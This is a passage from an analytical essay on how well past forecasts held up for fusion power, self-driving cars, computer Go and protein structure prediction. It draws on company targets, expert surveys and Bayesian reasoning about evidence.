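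The recent optimism has to be justified differently. Someone who in 2012 gave fusion a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median wait of 27.8 years, was putting that chance at about 2.5%. To shorten the median wait to 17.8 years by 2022, they would have had to raise the yearly chance to about 3.8%. Takeda and colleagues point to successful tokamak experiments in the late 1990s, later milestones at ITER and the National Ignition Facility, and then the arrival of private companies. Raising the chance by about half is not an outlandish response to these developments.

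Starting the count of past attempts again from zero is harder to defend. One version of Davidson's method measures past attempts by money spent. Private companies had raised about $14 billion by July 2026, while Holdren says the world has spent many tens of billions over nearly seventy years. By this measure, the private money adds substantially to the effort so far, but the earlier failures are still relevant.

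### Company targets up to late 2026

Most fusion companies still expect fusion power by the 2030s, as they did in 2021. *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021) reported that most firms in the industry's first survey expected fusion to be supplying the grid in that decade. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of firms now expect the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, up from just over two-thirds in 2021, and describes the increase as growing confidence.

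The comparison with 2025 suggests the opposite. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 38 of 45 firms (84%) expected a plant on the grid by 2040. The wording may have changed between the surveys, so the fall to 71% is only weak evidence of doubt. But Jones (2025) reports an earlier sign in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, where the number of firms expecting the first grid power in the late 2030s had risen from 7 to 14 in a year.

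In the same survey, the Fusion Industry Association asked firms about their own plans, and 31 of 41 said they would deliver power to the grid by 2035. Only 24 of 45 expected any fusion plant to do so by then. Not every firm answered both questions, which might explain the gap. If it doesn't, at least seven firms said they would deliver power by 2035 but didn't expect anyone to. The most likely explanation is that a company's date for its own plant is a target, and that its executives answer more like forecasters when asked about the whole industry. Only 15 of 44 firms expected a plant by 2035 that was cheap or efficient enough to be commercially viable.

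Few of the individual targets have come due, and the most aggressive have slipped. Helion, a company near Seattle, once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025, a spokesperson said Polaris would generate electricity later that year (S&P Global, *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025). Helion (2026) then announced that it was the first private company to achieve measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and a plasma at 150 million degrees Celsius, but neither milestone involved generating electricity. By September, the company had replaced the goal of "net electricity" with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which it could meet while using far more power than it made (Neuhauser, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, 2026). Helion said the old term was poorly defined and had caused confusion.

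Helion's first power plant, Orion, has also been delayed. The company had planned for it to supply Microsoft in 2028 and to reach at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune in February 2026 that the company was still on schedule to get its first electricity to the grid. That summer another executive said that "in no universe" would the plant reach full operation in 2028. The target is now full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Helion's website lists only "initial operations" for 2028 and doesn't define the term.

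These statements could all be true, because first electricity and full power are different events, but the change of wording makes it hard to see how far the forecast has moved. Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion replies that it can recover energy before its fuel cools, and much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

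Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded of the companies, has a nearer and clearer test. According to Jones, it expects SPARC, its demonstration tokamak, to reach scientific energy gain in 2027. Only one machine in the world had done so by August 2026, according to the company's own account, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The industry's published timeline, in a presentation by the Fusion Industry Association (2024), had put scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s and the first pilot plants in the early 2030s. If SPARC succeeds in 2027, proof of concept will have come a year or two late. The company has also published papers on the design of ARC, the power plant it plans for the early 2030s, and says they confirm that the plant would make more electricity than it uses. Some researchers told Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says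 plant will deliver electricity to grid*, that only results from a working reactor could validate the predictions.

In a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) modelled how much money fusion would save Europe's energy system and compared this with how much Europe is investing. The investment is so small next to the savings, they infer, that investors are acting as if commercial fusion had less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. They didn't survey experts, and the inference is shaky because most of the savings would go to electricity users rather than to the people who fund the reactors, so investors could think success likely and still invest little. The estimate also doesn't directly contradict the 24 of 45 firms that named a date by 2035, since a firm can name a year as its best guess without saying how likely it is.

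Holdren's own forecasts go back further than almost anyone's. In 1989 he chaired a US government committee that expected large-scale commercial fusion in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. In the Belfer Center note, which he updated in January 2026, he writes that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. His date has moved about twenty years in thirty-five, while a forecaster who assumed a known constant rate would have moved it the full thirty-five. Neither date has yet proved too late. However, Holdren says he has not followed fusion particularly closely since January 2017, so his bet may give too little weight to the magnets and private money on which the companies base their case.

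## Why did forecasts for self-driving cars slip, and did the sceptics then overcorrect?

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in parts of the United States and China. They arrived later than most carmakers and technology companies had promised, but earlier than some prominent sceptics thought possible. Both camps treated "self-driving cars" as a single event to forecast, although the term covered at least four separate events.

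### Four different arrivals

The earliest milestone was driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person has to watch the road and take over when needed. Tesla sells the best-known version as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Next came driverless service in a mapped area. Nobody sits at the wheel, but the car stays within boundaries its operator has chosen, and it may stop running in bad weather. Engineers call this Level 4, on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. The last milestone is for automated cars to cover a large share of all miles, which depends on factories, prices and laws as well as software.

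The gaps between these milestones are wide. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's car project, passed 300 million driverless miles in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). That is about 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*) notes that no company claims to have reached Level 5. He adds that "self-driving car" once suggested a family car that needed no driver, but now usually means a taxi with remote staff who help when it gets stuck.

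### What forecasters promised

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Even if the executives had privately given each date only a 20% chance, that would imply a probability of about 2% for eighteen misses in a row, assuming the outcomes were independent. The outcomes weren't independent, because every company was stuck on much the same technical problem. Brooks also judges strictly and does not count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. Even so, bad luck seems an unlikely explanation for the misses, and the executives had commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

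Surveys of experts gave later dates. In a 2019 J.D. Power survey reported by Just Auto, industry experts did not expect robotaxis to be ready for widespread use until 2025, and thought private buyers would wait at least 12 years for a fully autonomous car.

The consultancy McKinsey has repeated its survey, so we can see the dates move. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that between 2021 and 2023 the expected dates slipped by two to three years on average. Two years had passed, so the experts thought the technology was no closer than before and perhaps further away. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports a further slip of one to two years by 2025. For large-scale robotaxis, the date moved from 2029 to 2030, which cut the wait from six years to five. (The 2023 report had said "by 2030", in which case the date hardly moved at all.)

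A forecaster who assumed a known, constant hazard rate would have moved the date later by exactly two years each time. The first slip was longer than that, which would be justified only by some bad news, and the second was slightly shorter, which would be justified only by a little good news. However, different people may have answered in each wave.

| Forecaster and year | Milestone | Date given | Later revision | Position in late 2026 |
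|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | Within five years | None as explicit | Three years late: Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without human input | End of 2017 | Several new dates | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | High-volume driverless ride-hailing cars in a mapped area | 2021 | 2022 | Ford abandoned the plan in 2022 |
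| Steven Shladover, University of California, Berkeley, 2016 | Cars that can drive in every situation | About 2075 | None | Open |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Postponed with no new date | Its subsidiary Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in one major US city | Not before 2032 | None | Waymo offered something very close by 2024 |
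| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Now accepts services with remote help | Open, with Waymo in about 15 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Several new dates | Missed |
| J.D. Power's experts, 2019 | Robotaxis ready for widespread use | 2025 | None | Roughly right for a few US cities |
| McKinsey's experts, 2023 | Robotaxis at large scale | 2029 or 2030 | 2030, in the 2025 survey | Open |
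| Tesla, October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars | 2027 | None yet | Open |

### Why good demonstrations misled

In August 2012, Google announced that its test cars had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car as safe as the average driver would have a 99.7% chance of covering 300,000 miles without one. A car a hundred times as dangerous would still have a 74% chance.

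The likelihood ratio is 0.997/0.741, or about 1.35. Someone who thought these two descriptions of the car equally likely should have raised their estimate of the chance that it was as safe as a human driver from 50% to 57%. Even that increase is too large, because the test cars carried people who could take over before a crash. A coast-to-coast drive of 3,000 miles is even weaker evidence about fatal crashes, because a car a thousand times as dangerous as a human driver would complete it without one 97% of the time.

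To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer fatal crashes than people do, its developer would need about 300 million miles without one. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million. Waymo's fleet took until October 2026 to drive the first of those distances. (The comparison is rough, since the human average includes country roads and freeways, where taxis do less of their driving.)

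Small collisions are common enough to be informative much sooner. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to report that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact. That is 6 per million miles, down from about 10 in the previous quarter. An analyst can see an improvement like that within months, but to use it as evidence about deaths, they have to assume that whatever prevents scrapes also prevents fatal crashes.

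Rare situations also explain why early progress was a poor guide to later progress. A car might fail in one common situation every 10 miles, and in each of 1,000 unusual situations once every million miles. Engineers soon find the common fault, and fixing it raises the average distance between failures from about 10 miles to 1,000. Another 10,000 miles of testing reveals only about ten of the unusual faults, and fixing those raises the average to only about 1,010 miles. Anyone who extrapolated from the first fix would have expected another hundredfold gain.

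Some failures appear only when many cars meet the same problem at once, so successful individual trips don't reveal them. Brooks describes a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, that left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. This had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked busy junctions.

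### The pessimistic years

The industry became less optimistic in 2018. That March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In November, Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, said that self-driving cars would always have some constraints. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022. Most of this correction was sensible, because forecasters who moved their dates back were replacing dates based on demonstrations that could not support them.

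Cruise's collapse is a better test of whether the sceptics went too far. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then dragged her along the road. Cruise was not open with the authorities about the incident. California suspended its permits, and General Motors halted the service, then disbanded it in December 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated" when officials ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers in the same city.

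Suppose one of the two leading companies had a 50% chance of failing as Cruise did even if driverless taxis were workable, and an 80% chance if they were not. Those numbers are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 0.625, so Cruise's failure should have lowered a 50% forecast that driverless taxis were workable to 38%. A sceptic who went much lower needed a reason to think that Waymo would fail too. Brooks offered one in January 2024. Cruise had admitted that people intervened in its cars' driving a few percent of the time, and he argued that one had to assume the same of Waymo until it clearly said otherwise.

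Remote help did not prevent rapid growth. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 200,000 a week in early 2025 to 450,000 that December. Forecasters had better reason to stay cautious about wider adoption. The World Economic Forum (2025) still expected large-scale use to take longer than most people had anticipated.

### How Brooks scored himself

Brooks published his predictions on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every January since. Few forecasters check their predictions so regularly. But most of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if the event happens sooner. He also gave no probabilities, so a long list of correct predictions could reflect good judgement or merely distant dates.

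His boldest prediction was that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not arrive before 2032. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He declined to count it because remote staff assist the cars and because the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. He is a regular customer and complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house.

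In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the first objection for a different prediction. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he accepts remotely assisted taxis when counting cities for his 50-city prediction, but leaves the 2032 prediction open. He expects Waymo to fall well short of 50 cities before 2028 even under this looser rule. If he applied the rule to the 2032 prediction, his complaint about stopping places would be the only remaining reason not to count that prediction as wrong.

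He was too optimistic in other forecasts. He thought a freeway might have a lane reserved for driverless cars as early as 2021, but no such lane exists. He also thought a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, a forecast he now says is "in grave danger".

### Services in late 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Sacra counts 14, with about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 trips a week in early November. California had about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard. Waymo stopped using freeways in May after safety incidents, and weekly rides in the state fell before recovering in September.

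Waymo has expanded faster in 2026 than Brooks forecast, but more slowly than it forecast itself. In January, Brooks thought it had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten. In February, when it was operating in six metropolitan areas, Waymo said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine. It now plans to increase its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

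Remote workers still affect the economics of self-driving cars. Brooks wrote in January that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. The California data show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles, but may omit requests that staff answered without the car stopping. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, so sceptics who doubted that the business would be profitable have not yet been proved wrong.

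Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller but has changed quickly. It began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk then promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, but a month later spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. By November 2026, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities where Tesla carried passengers with no safety monitor in the car: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Musk had promised service in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Phoenix, Las Vegas and San Francisco by the end of 2025, but the last three are not on the list.

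In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported a peak of 250,000 rides a week with no driver in the car in October 2025. By then, its competitor Pony.ai was also charging for rides without a safety driver in several large cities.

### Where the sceptics went wrong

The clearest pessimistic error was Brooks's forecast that driverless service in a mapped area would arrive no earlier than 2032, which was about eight years too late on any ordinary reading. The forecast also looks overconfident given what he could have known. Waymo had begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix two months before he published, and a date fourteen years away implied that this work had almost no chance of succeeding sooner. J.D. Power's experts, answering in 2019 when the mood was pessimistic, came much closer with 2025.

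The pessimists have so far been right about self-driving cars that can drive anywhere and about ones that private buyers can own. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year. Tesla has made similar promises for a decade.

Brooks's 50-city prediction also looks safe, though by a smaller margin than he thought. He reasoned in mid-2026 that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Starting from 15, it would need slightly more than three times as many. The 15 cities Waymo lists as next would bring it to 30, and of Tesla's seven cities, only Fort Worth is outside the areas Waymo already serves.

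His verdict on Tesla became outdated sooner. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla put that vehicle, the Cybercab, into service in Austin on September 3 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). His doubts about scale have held up better. By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had driven about 2 million miles without a monitor, less than 1% of Waymo's total.

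## Why did Go and protein folding arrive sooner than many experts expected?

Fusion companies and carmakers missed dates that they had set themselves, whereas specialists in the board game Go and in predicting the shapes of proteins gave dates that were too late. The two surprises had different causes. Go programs had improved at a fairly steady rate for three decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend in 2012 would have been about right. Protein specialists had no steady trend to extend, because their scores had barely moved for ten years and then jumped twice.

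### Forecasts about Go, 1997 to 2014

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Go became the usual example of a game that computers could not master. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves on a turn, compared with about 40 in chess (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014, *Go-bot, go*). Programmers also had no simple way to work out who was ahead. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it.

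In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as adding that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. This comparison showed how weak the programs were at the time, but to predict when they would beat humans, Hut needed evidence of how quickly they were improving.

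Ten years later, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, made a much better forecast. He wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Hsu was right about the date but mostly wrong about the method. He expected the machine to win by brute force, searching perhaps a trillion positions a second, whereas AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to pick out promising moves and judge who was ahead.

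In 2014 a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat the best players without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Hsu had also estimated ten years in 2007. Repeating that estimate would make sense for someone who assumed that the chance of success was the same each year, but Go programs had become far stronger since 2007, and their programmers could measure that progress.

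In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also suggested that Go programs might reach the level of the best human players in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had worked on computer Go for years, wrote in July 2014 that programs would "eventually" match the grand masters, but gave no date.

### The show of hands in 2012

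In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with an event that it expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to attend. During a panel discussion, someone asked about the prospects for computer Go. The question went first to Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess.

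Thompson began by recalling a computer chess championship in about 1980, where someone asked the participants when a machine would beat the world chess champion. By his account, everyone but him was far too optimistic.

The questioner then asked the audience for a show of hands on Go, calling out waits from about 90 years down to 10. A fair number of people chose 10. When he asked who thought it would take less than 10 years, one man raised his hand, and the room laughed. When asked why, the man mentioned progress in areas such as facial expression analysis, which had nothing to do with how AlphaGo won. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months after the show of hands.

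Thompson's story may have pushed the answers later, and the laughter can't have encouraged anyone else to raise a hand. The story was also a one-sided lesson, because Thompson's colleagues had been too optimistic but he had been too pessimistic. He had predicted that a computer would beat the chess champion by 2011, and Deep Blue did it fourteen years earlier, in 1997.

The poll is weak evidence about experts. Some people seem to have taken "10 years" to mean "about 10 years" and others to mean "within 10 years". Someone who expected eight years could have raised a hand at 10 and then lowered it, thinking they had already answered. Counting down from a high number may also have encouraged longer estimates, because people who were unsure had to decide whether to raise a hand at 50 before they heard 20. Many in the audience never raised a hand.

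They were also not Go specialists. The poll is reasonable evidence that eminent computer scientists did not know how strong Go programs had become, but it provides little evidence about the people writing them.

### Where the trend was heading

Go players measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. One of the best records came from Zen19, which played people on a public server and gained close to one amateur dan a year, or about one stone.

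By June 2012, Zen19 had reached 5 dan. The best professionals were less than five stones stronger, so a program improving by one stone a year would catch them by about 2017. In March 2012, Zen had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap, which implied 2016 at the same rate. Rating systems differ, and either estimate could be wrong by a stone or two. A fair forecast at the time would have been 2016 or 2017, give or take two years.

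Bostrom used the same rate of improvement and arrived at a date around 2024. He may have assumed that professional grades are as far apart as amateur ones, when they are much closer together. If so, his error came from misreading the scale rather than from extrapolating the trend.

Nobody at the centenary could have read Grace's report, which she published in December 2013, but the server's ratings were already public. Before AlphaGo appeared, AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* used her chart to argue that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close.

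### Did the specialists ignore the trend or doubt it?

The Turing audience probably didn't know about the trend, but the people writing Go programs certainly did, and they had reasons to doubt it would last.

The Go programs used a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To compare two moves, a program plays out thousands of largely random games from each and counts how often it wins. This let programmers avoid the problem of judging a position. The program plays more games from the moves that are doing well, so it explores promising lines more deeply. In August 2009, a program called Fuego used this method to beat one of the world's top players without a handicap, though on a small 9-by-9 board.

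Schaeffer and colleagues, who had developed Fuego, wrote that programs had improved dramatically after researchers adopted the method around 2005, but that progress had since slowed. The best full-board result they cited was Crazy Stone's win over a top professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. Zen had needed the same handicap in March 2012, so by this measure programs had made no progress in two years. Grace attributed roughly half of the past gains to better hardware, but each doubling of computing power was adding less strength than the one before.

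These were sensible reasons to trust the trend less, but they did not justify a ten-year forecast. Progress in Go had always been uneven. In an earlier series of matches against strong young players, which Grace also charted, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then did not improve during another three-year stretch.

Suppose a specialist in 2014 had started with a 25% chance that the trend was over, and that two flat years were 80% likely if it was over and 30% likely if it wasn't. These numbers are invented but generous to the doubters. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, which raises the chance that the trend was over to 47%. That leaves a 53% chance that the trend was continuing, and the trend pointed to a winning program around 2018, or 2020 with a two-stone error. Justifying a median forecast of 2024 would have required much stronger evidence of a stall.

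AlphaGo beat the trend as it looked in 2014 by about two years, partly because it used a new method and partly because Google could supply far more computing power than earlier developers had. Grace notes that most earlier programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. The same version of AlphaGo ranged from amateur to professional strength depending on the hardware it ran on.

### The update in January 2016

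On December 22, 2015, Metaculus opened a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). The forecast stood at about 20% in its early weeks. On January 27, 2016, DeepMind announced in *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) that its program had beaten Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. When the question opened, a machine had already done what the forecasters thought unlikely, but DeepMind had kept the result secret. The match also didn't count toward the question, which covered only 2016.

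The forecast rose to 90% by the time the question closed on March 1. The evidence justified the likelihood ratio of 36 needed to move from 20% to 90%. DeepMind could not have announced five straight wins against a professional without a strong program, and a program that strong was very likely to win at least one more such match in 2016. DeepMind had arranged for it to play Lee Sedol in March.

Forecasters remained cautious. Beating Lee was much harder than beating Fan, and on the eve of the match two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. It won by four games to one.

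### How scientists score protein predictions

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, and finding it in a laboratory can be slow and expensive. For decades, biologists tried to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues describe how they run it in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or are about to find, but have not made public, so that nobody can adjust a method to fit a known answer. They send out the amino acid sequences, and research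 groups usually have three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare these with the laboratory results.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula. Assessors line up the predicted and real shapes, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

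A random prediction scores about 20. At 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 90 most of the remaining differences between the prediction and the laboratory result could be errors in the laboratory result.

### What protein specialists expected

Few people recorded forecasts of when scientists would solve protein structure prediction. The field had no equivalent of the 2012 show of hands, and most claims that experts were surprised come from interviews and articles after the breakthrough. According to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024), researchers were used to small improvements and had little reason to expect anything larger in 2020. The best record from before the breakthrough comes from one specialist, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed in the 2018 round and wrote long essays about that round and the next.

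AlQuraishi's essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation in protein structure prediction, followed by substantial progress in 2014 and 2016. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post based on the essay, reports that the best group's average score on the hardest proteins was about 40 before the 2018 round. DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 with AlphaFold and raised that score to about 58. AlQuraishi calculated that this gain was about 1.8 times the recent rate of improvement per round.

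He wrote that if the faster trend continued, the problem might be solved in four years, in the limited sense of getting the overall shape right. He also gave reasons to doubt that it would continue. Further progress would probably need new ideas, and some of the jump might have been a one-time effect of DeepMind entering the field. *AlphaFold*, a post by the team behind the protein-folding computer game Foldit, called the program a significant step but said that the problem was still far from solved.

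Two years later, AlQuraishi compared his expectations with the results in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020):

| Level of accuracy | When he had expected it | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape right, with a median score of 70 to 90 | 2022 | Median score of 92.4 |
| Fine detail right, with most scores above 90 | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of proteins above 90 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms along the protein's backbone | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |

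He had not published the forecast for the late 2020s, so it depends on his memory, but his account of hearing the news suggests that he was really surprised. When he learned that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, a few days before he heard the actual figure, he guessed a median of about 80. That would have been four years of expected progress in two, which already impressed him.

AlQuraishi's published forecast came closer on the hardest proteins, which had been the measure of progress in 2018. He wrote that year that an average of about 85 might be possible in four years. The organisers' trend line for those proteins rose from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020, so on that measure his forecast was only about two years too late. The median of 92.4 also covers easier proteins, for which scientists already knew the shapes of close relatives.

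### Was the slow forecast reasonable?

AlQuraishi interpreted the evidence from 2018 fairly well. He allowed that one exceptional round could mean either a permanently faster pace or a single boost from a strong new team. His forecast was also close to what the other groups achieved. The best of them had an error of about 4 ångströms in 2020, the level he had expected for 2022.

AlQuraishi did have some evidence that faster progress was possible. The academic groups mostly kept their methods secret until each round was over, so they learned from each other only every two years. In 2018, one group had found a better way to estimate the distances between parts of a protein, and another had a better way to turn such estimates into a shape. He thought that together they might have matched AlphaFold. Researchers therefore collectively knew more than the public scores showed, and a company whose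 staff shared ideas every day could use that knowledge sooner.

A mistaken belief about the method also lowered expectations. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a separate category for refining rough predictions. They assumed that learning patterns from known proteins could improve predictions only up to a point, and that atomic accuracy would require simulating physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this assumption now seemed to be incorrect. AlQuraishi also said he might once have thought such accuracy was impossible without physics. Anyone who held this view would have discounted rapid progress in pattern learning, expecting it to stop short of atomic accuracy.

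Extending past trends would have worked better for Go than for protein folding. A forecaster in 2012 could have predicted the right date for Go from public ratings. A protein specialist in 2016 who extended the previous decade's scores would have been far too pessimistic. Even extending the jump of 2018 gave a score of about 76 on the hardest proteins in 2020, which was still too low. To do better, specialists would have had to predict the new method.

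### Did people then expect too much?

When the 2020 results came out, the organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins, and many people shortened this to "protein folding is solved". AlQuraishi agreed with the narrower claim but listed several other problems that people also call protein folding, including how proteins fit together, which shapes a protein can switch between, and how it folds. He thought AlphaFold 2 had made little progress on the last of these. IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* quotes the organisers' press notes, which described groups of proteins as "a next frontier".

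People who expected the success to extend soon to these groups, known as complexes, were partly right. In 2021 the organisers still reported little progress on them, but by the 2022 round AlphaFold's methods had brought a gain that *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) calls huge. The further gain by the 2024 round was smaller. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem unsolved and reports that even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of that round's complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult.

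Predicting the structure of RNA, a different kind of molecule, was a clearer disappointment. In 2024 the best deep-learning systems, which use large neural networks, were still no better than traditional methods. Almost all the predictions were poor unless scientists already knew the structure of a similar RNA molecule. The organisers think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. A forecaster in 2020 could have taken this shortage into account. AlQuraishi pointed out that year that machine learning needs plenty of representative data, and he expected work on drug molecules to be harder because the data were worse and companies kept much of them private.

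People most often asked him whether AlphaFold 2 would transform drug discovery, and he thought it probably wouldn't in the short term. Finding a protein's shape helps at the start of a drug's development, but most of the cost comes later. Chemists also need to know the protein's shape with the drug attached, often with an error of less than an ångström, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins on their own.

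The 2024 round tested part of this with 228 protein-and-drug structures from two pharmaceutical companies. AlphaFold 3, a later version that can model attached molecules, placed them more accurately than every competing group did. For almost every structure, though, at least one of those groups submitted an accurate answer. The organisers considered these structures relatively easy because the proteins were well-known drug targets, and predictions often still fell short of laboratory accuracy. The results show real progress since 2020, but the round did not test whether the resulting drugs work in patients.

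CASP met again in Rome in late 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a Chinese team came first in several categories, including antibody complexes, by combining several prediction programs and selecting the best result. Rankings alone can't show how much of the remaining gap the team closed.

It is hard to say how many people overreacted in 2020, because enthusiasts seldom attached dates or probabilities to their claims. Expecting the accuracy achieved for single proteins to extend quickly to RNA was too optimistic, but within two years it was clear that AlphaFold 2 mattered for more than single proteins.

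### What the two cases have in common

Both fields had a clear public score. This should have made progress easier to forecast, and in Go it did for anyone who looked. It also made the problems attractive to outsiders. AlQuraishi wrote that DeepMind liked problems with well-defined goals and measures of success. CASP ranked entrants every two years. A forecaster who sees a famous problem with a reliable score, plenty of data and a small or fragmented field should allow for the chance that a rich newcomer will take it on.

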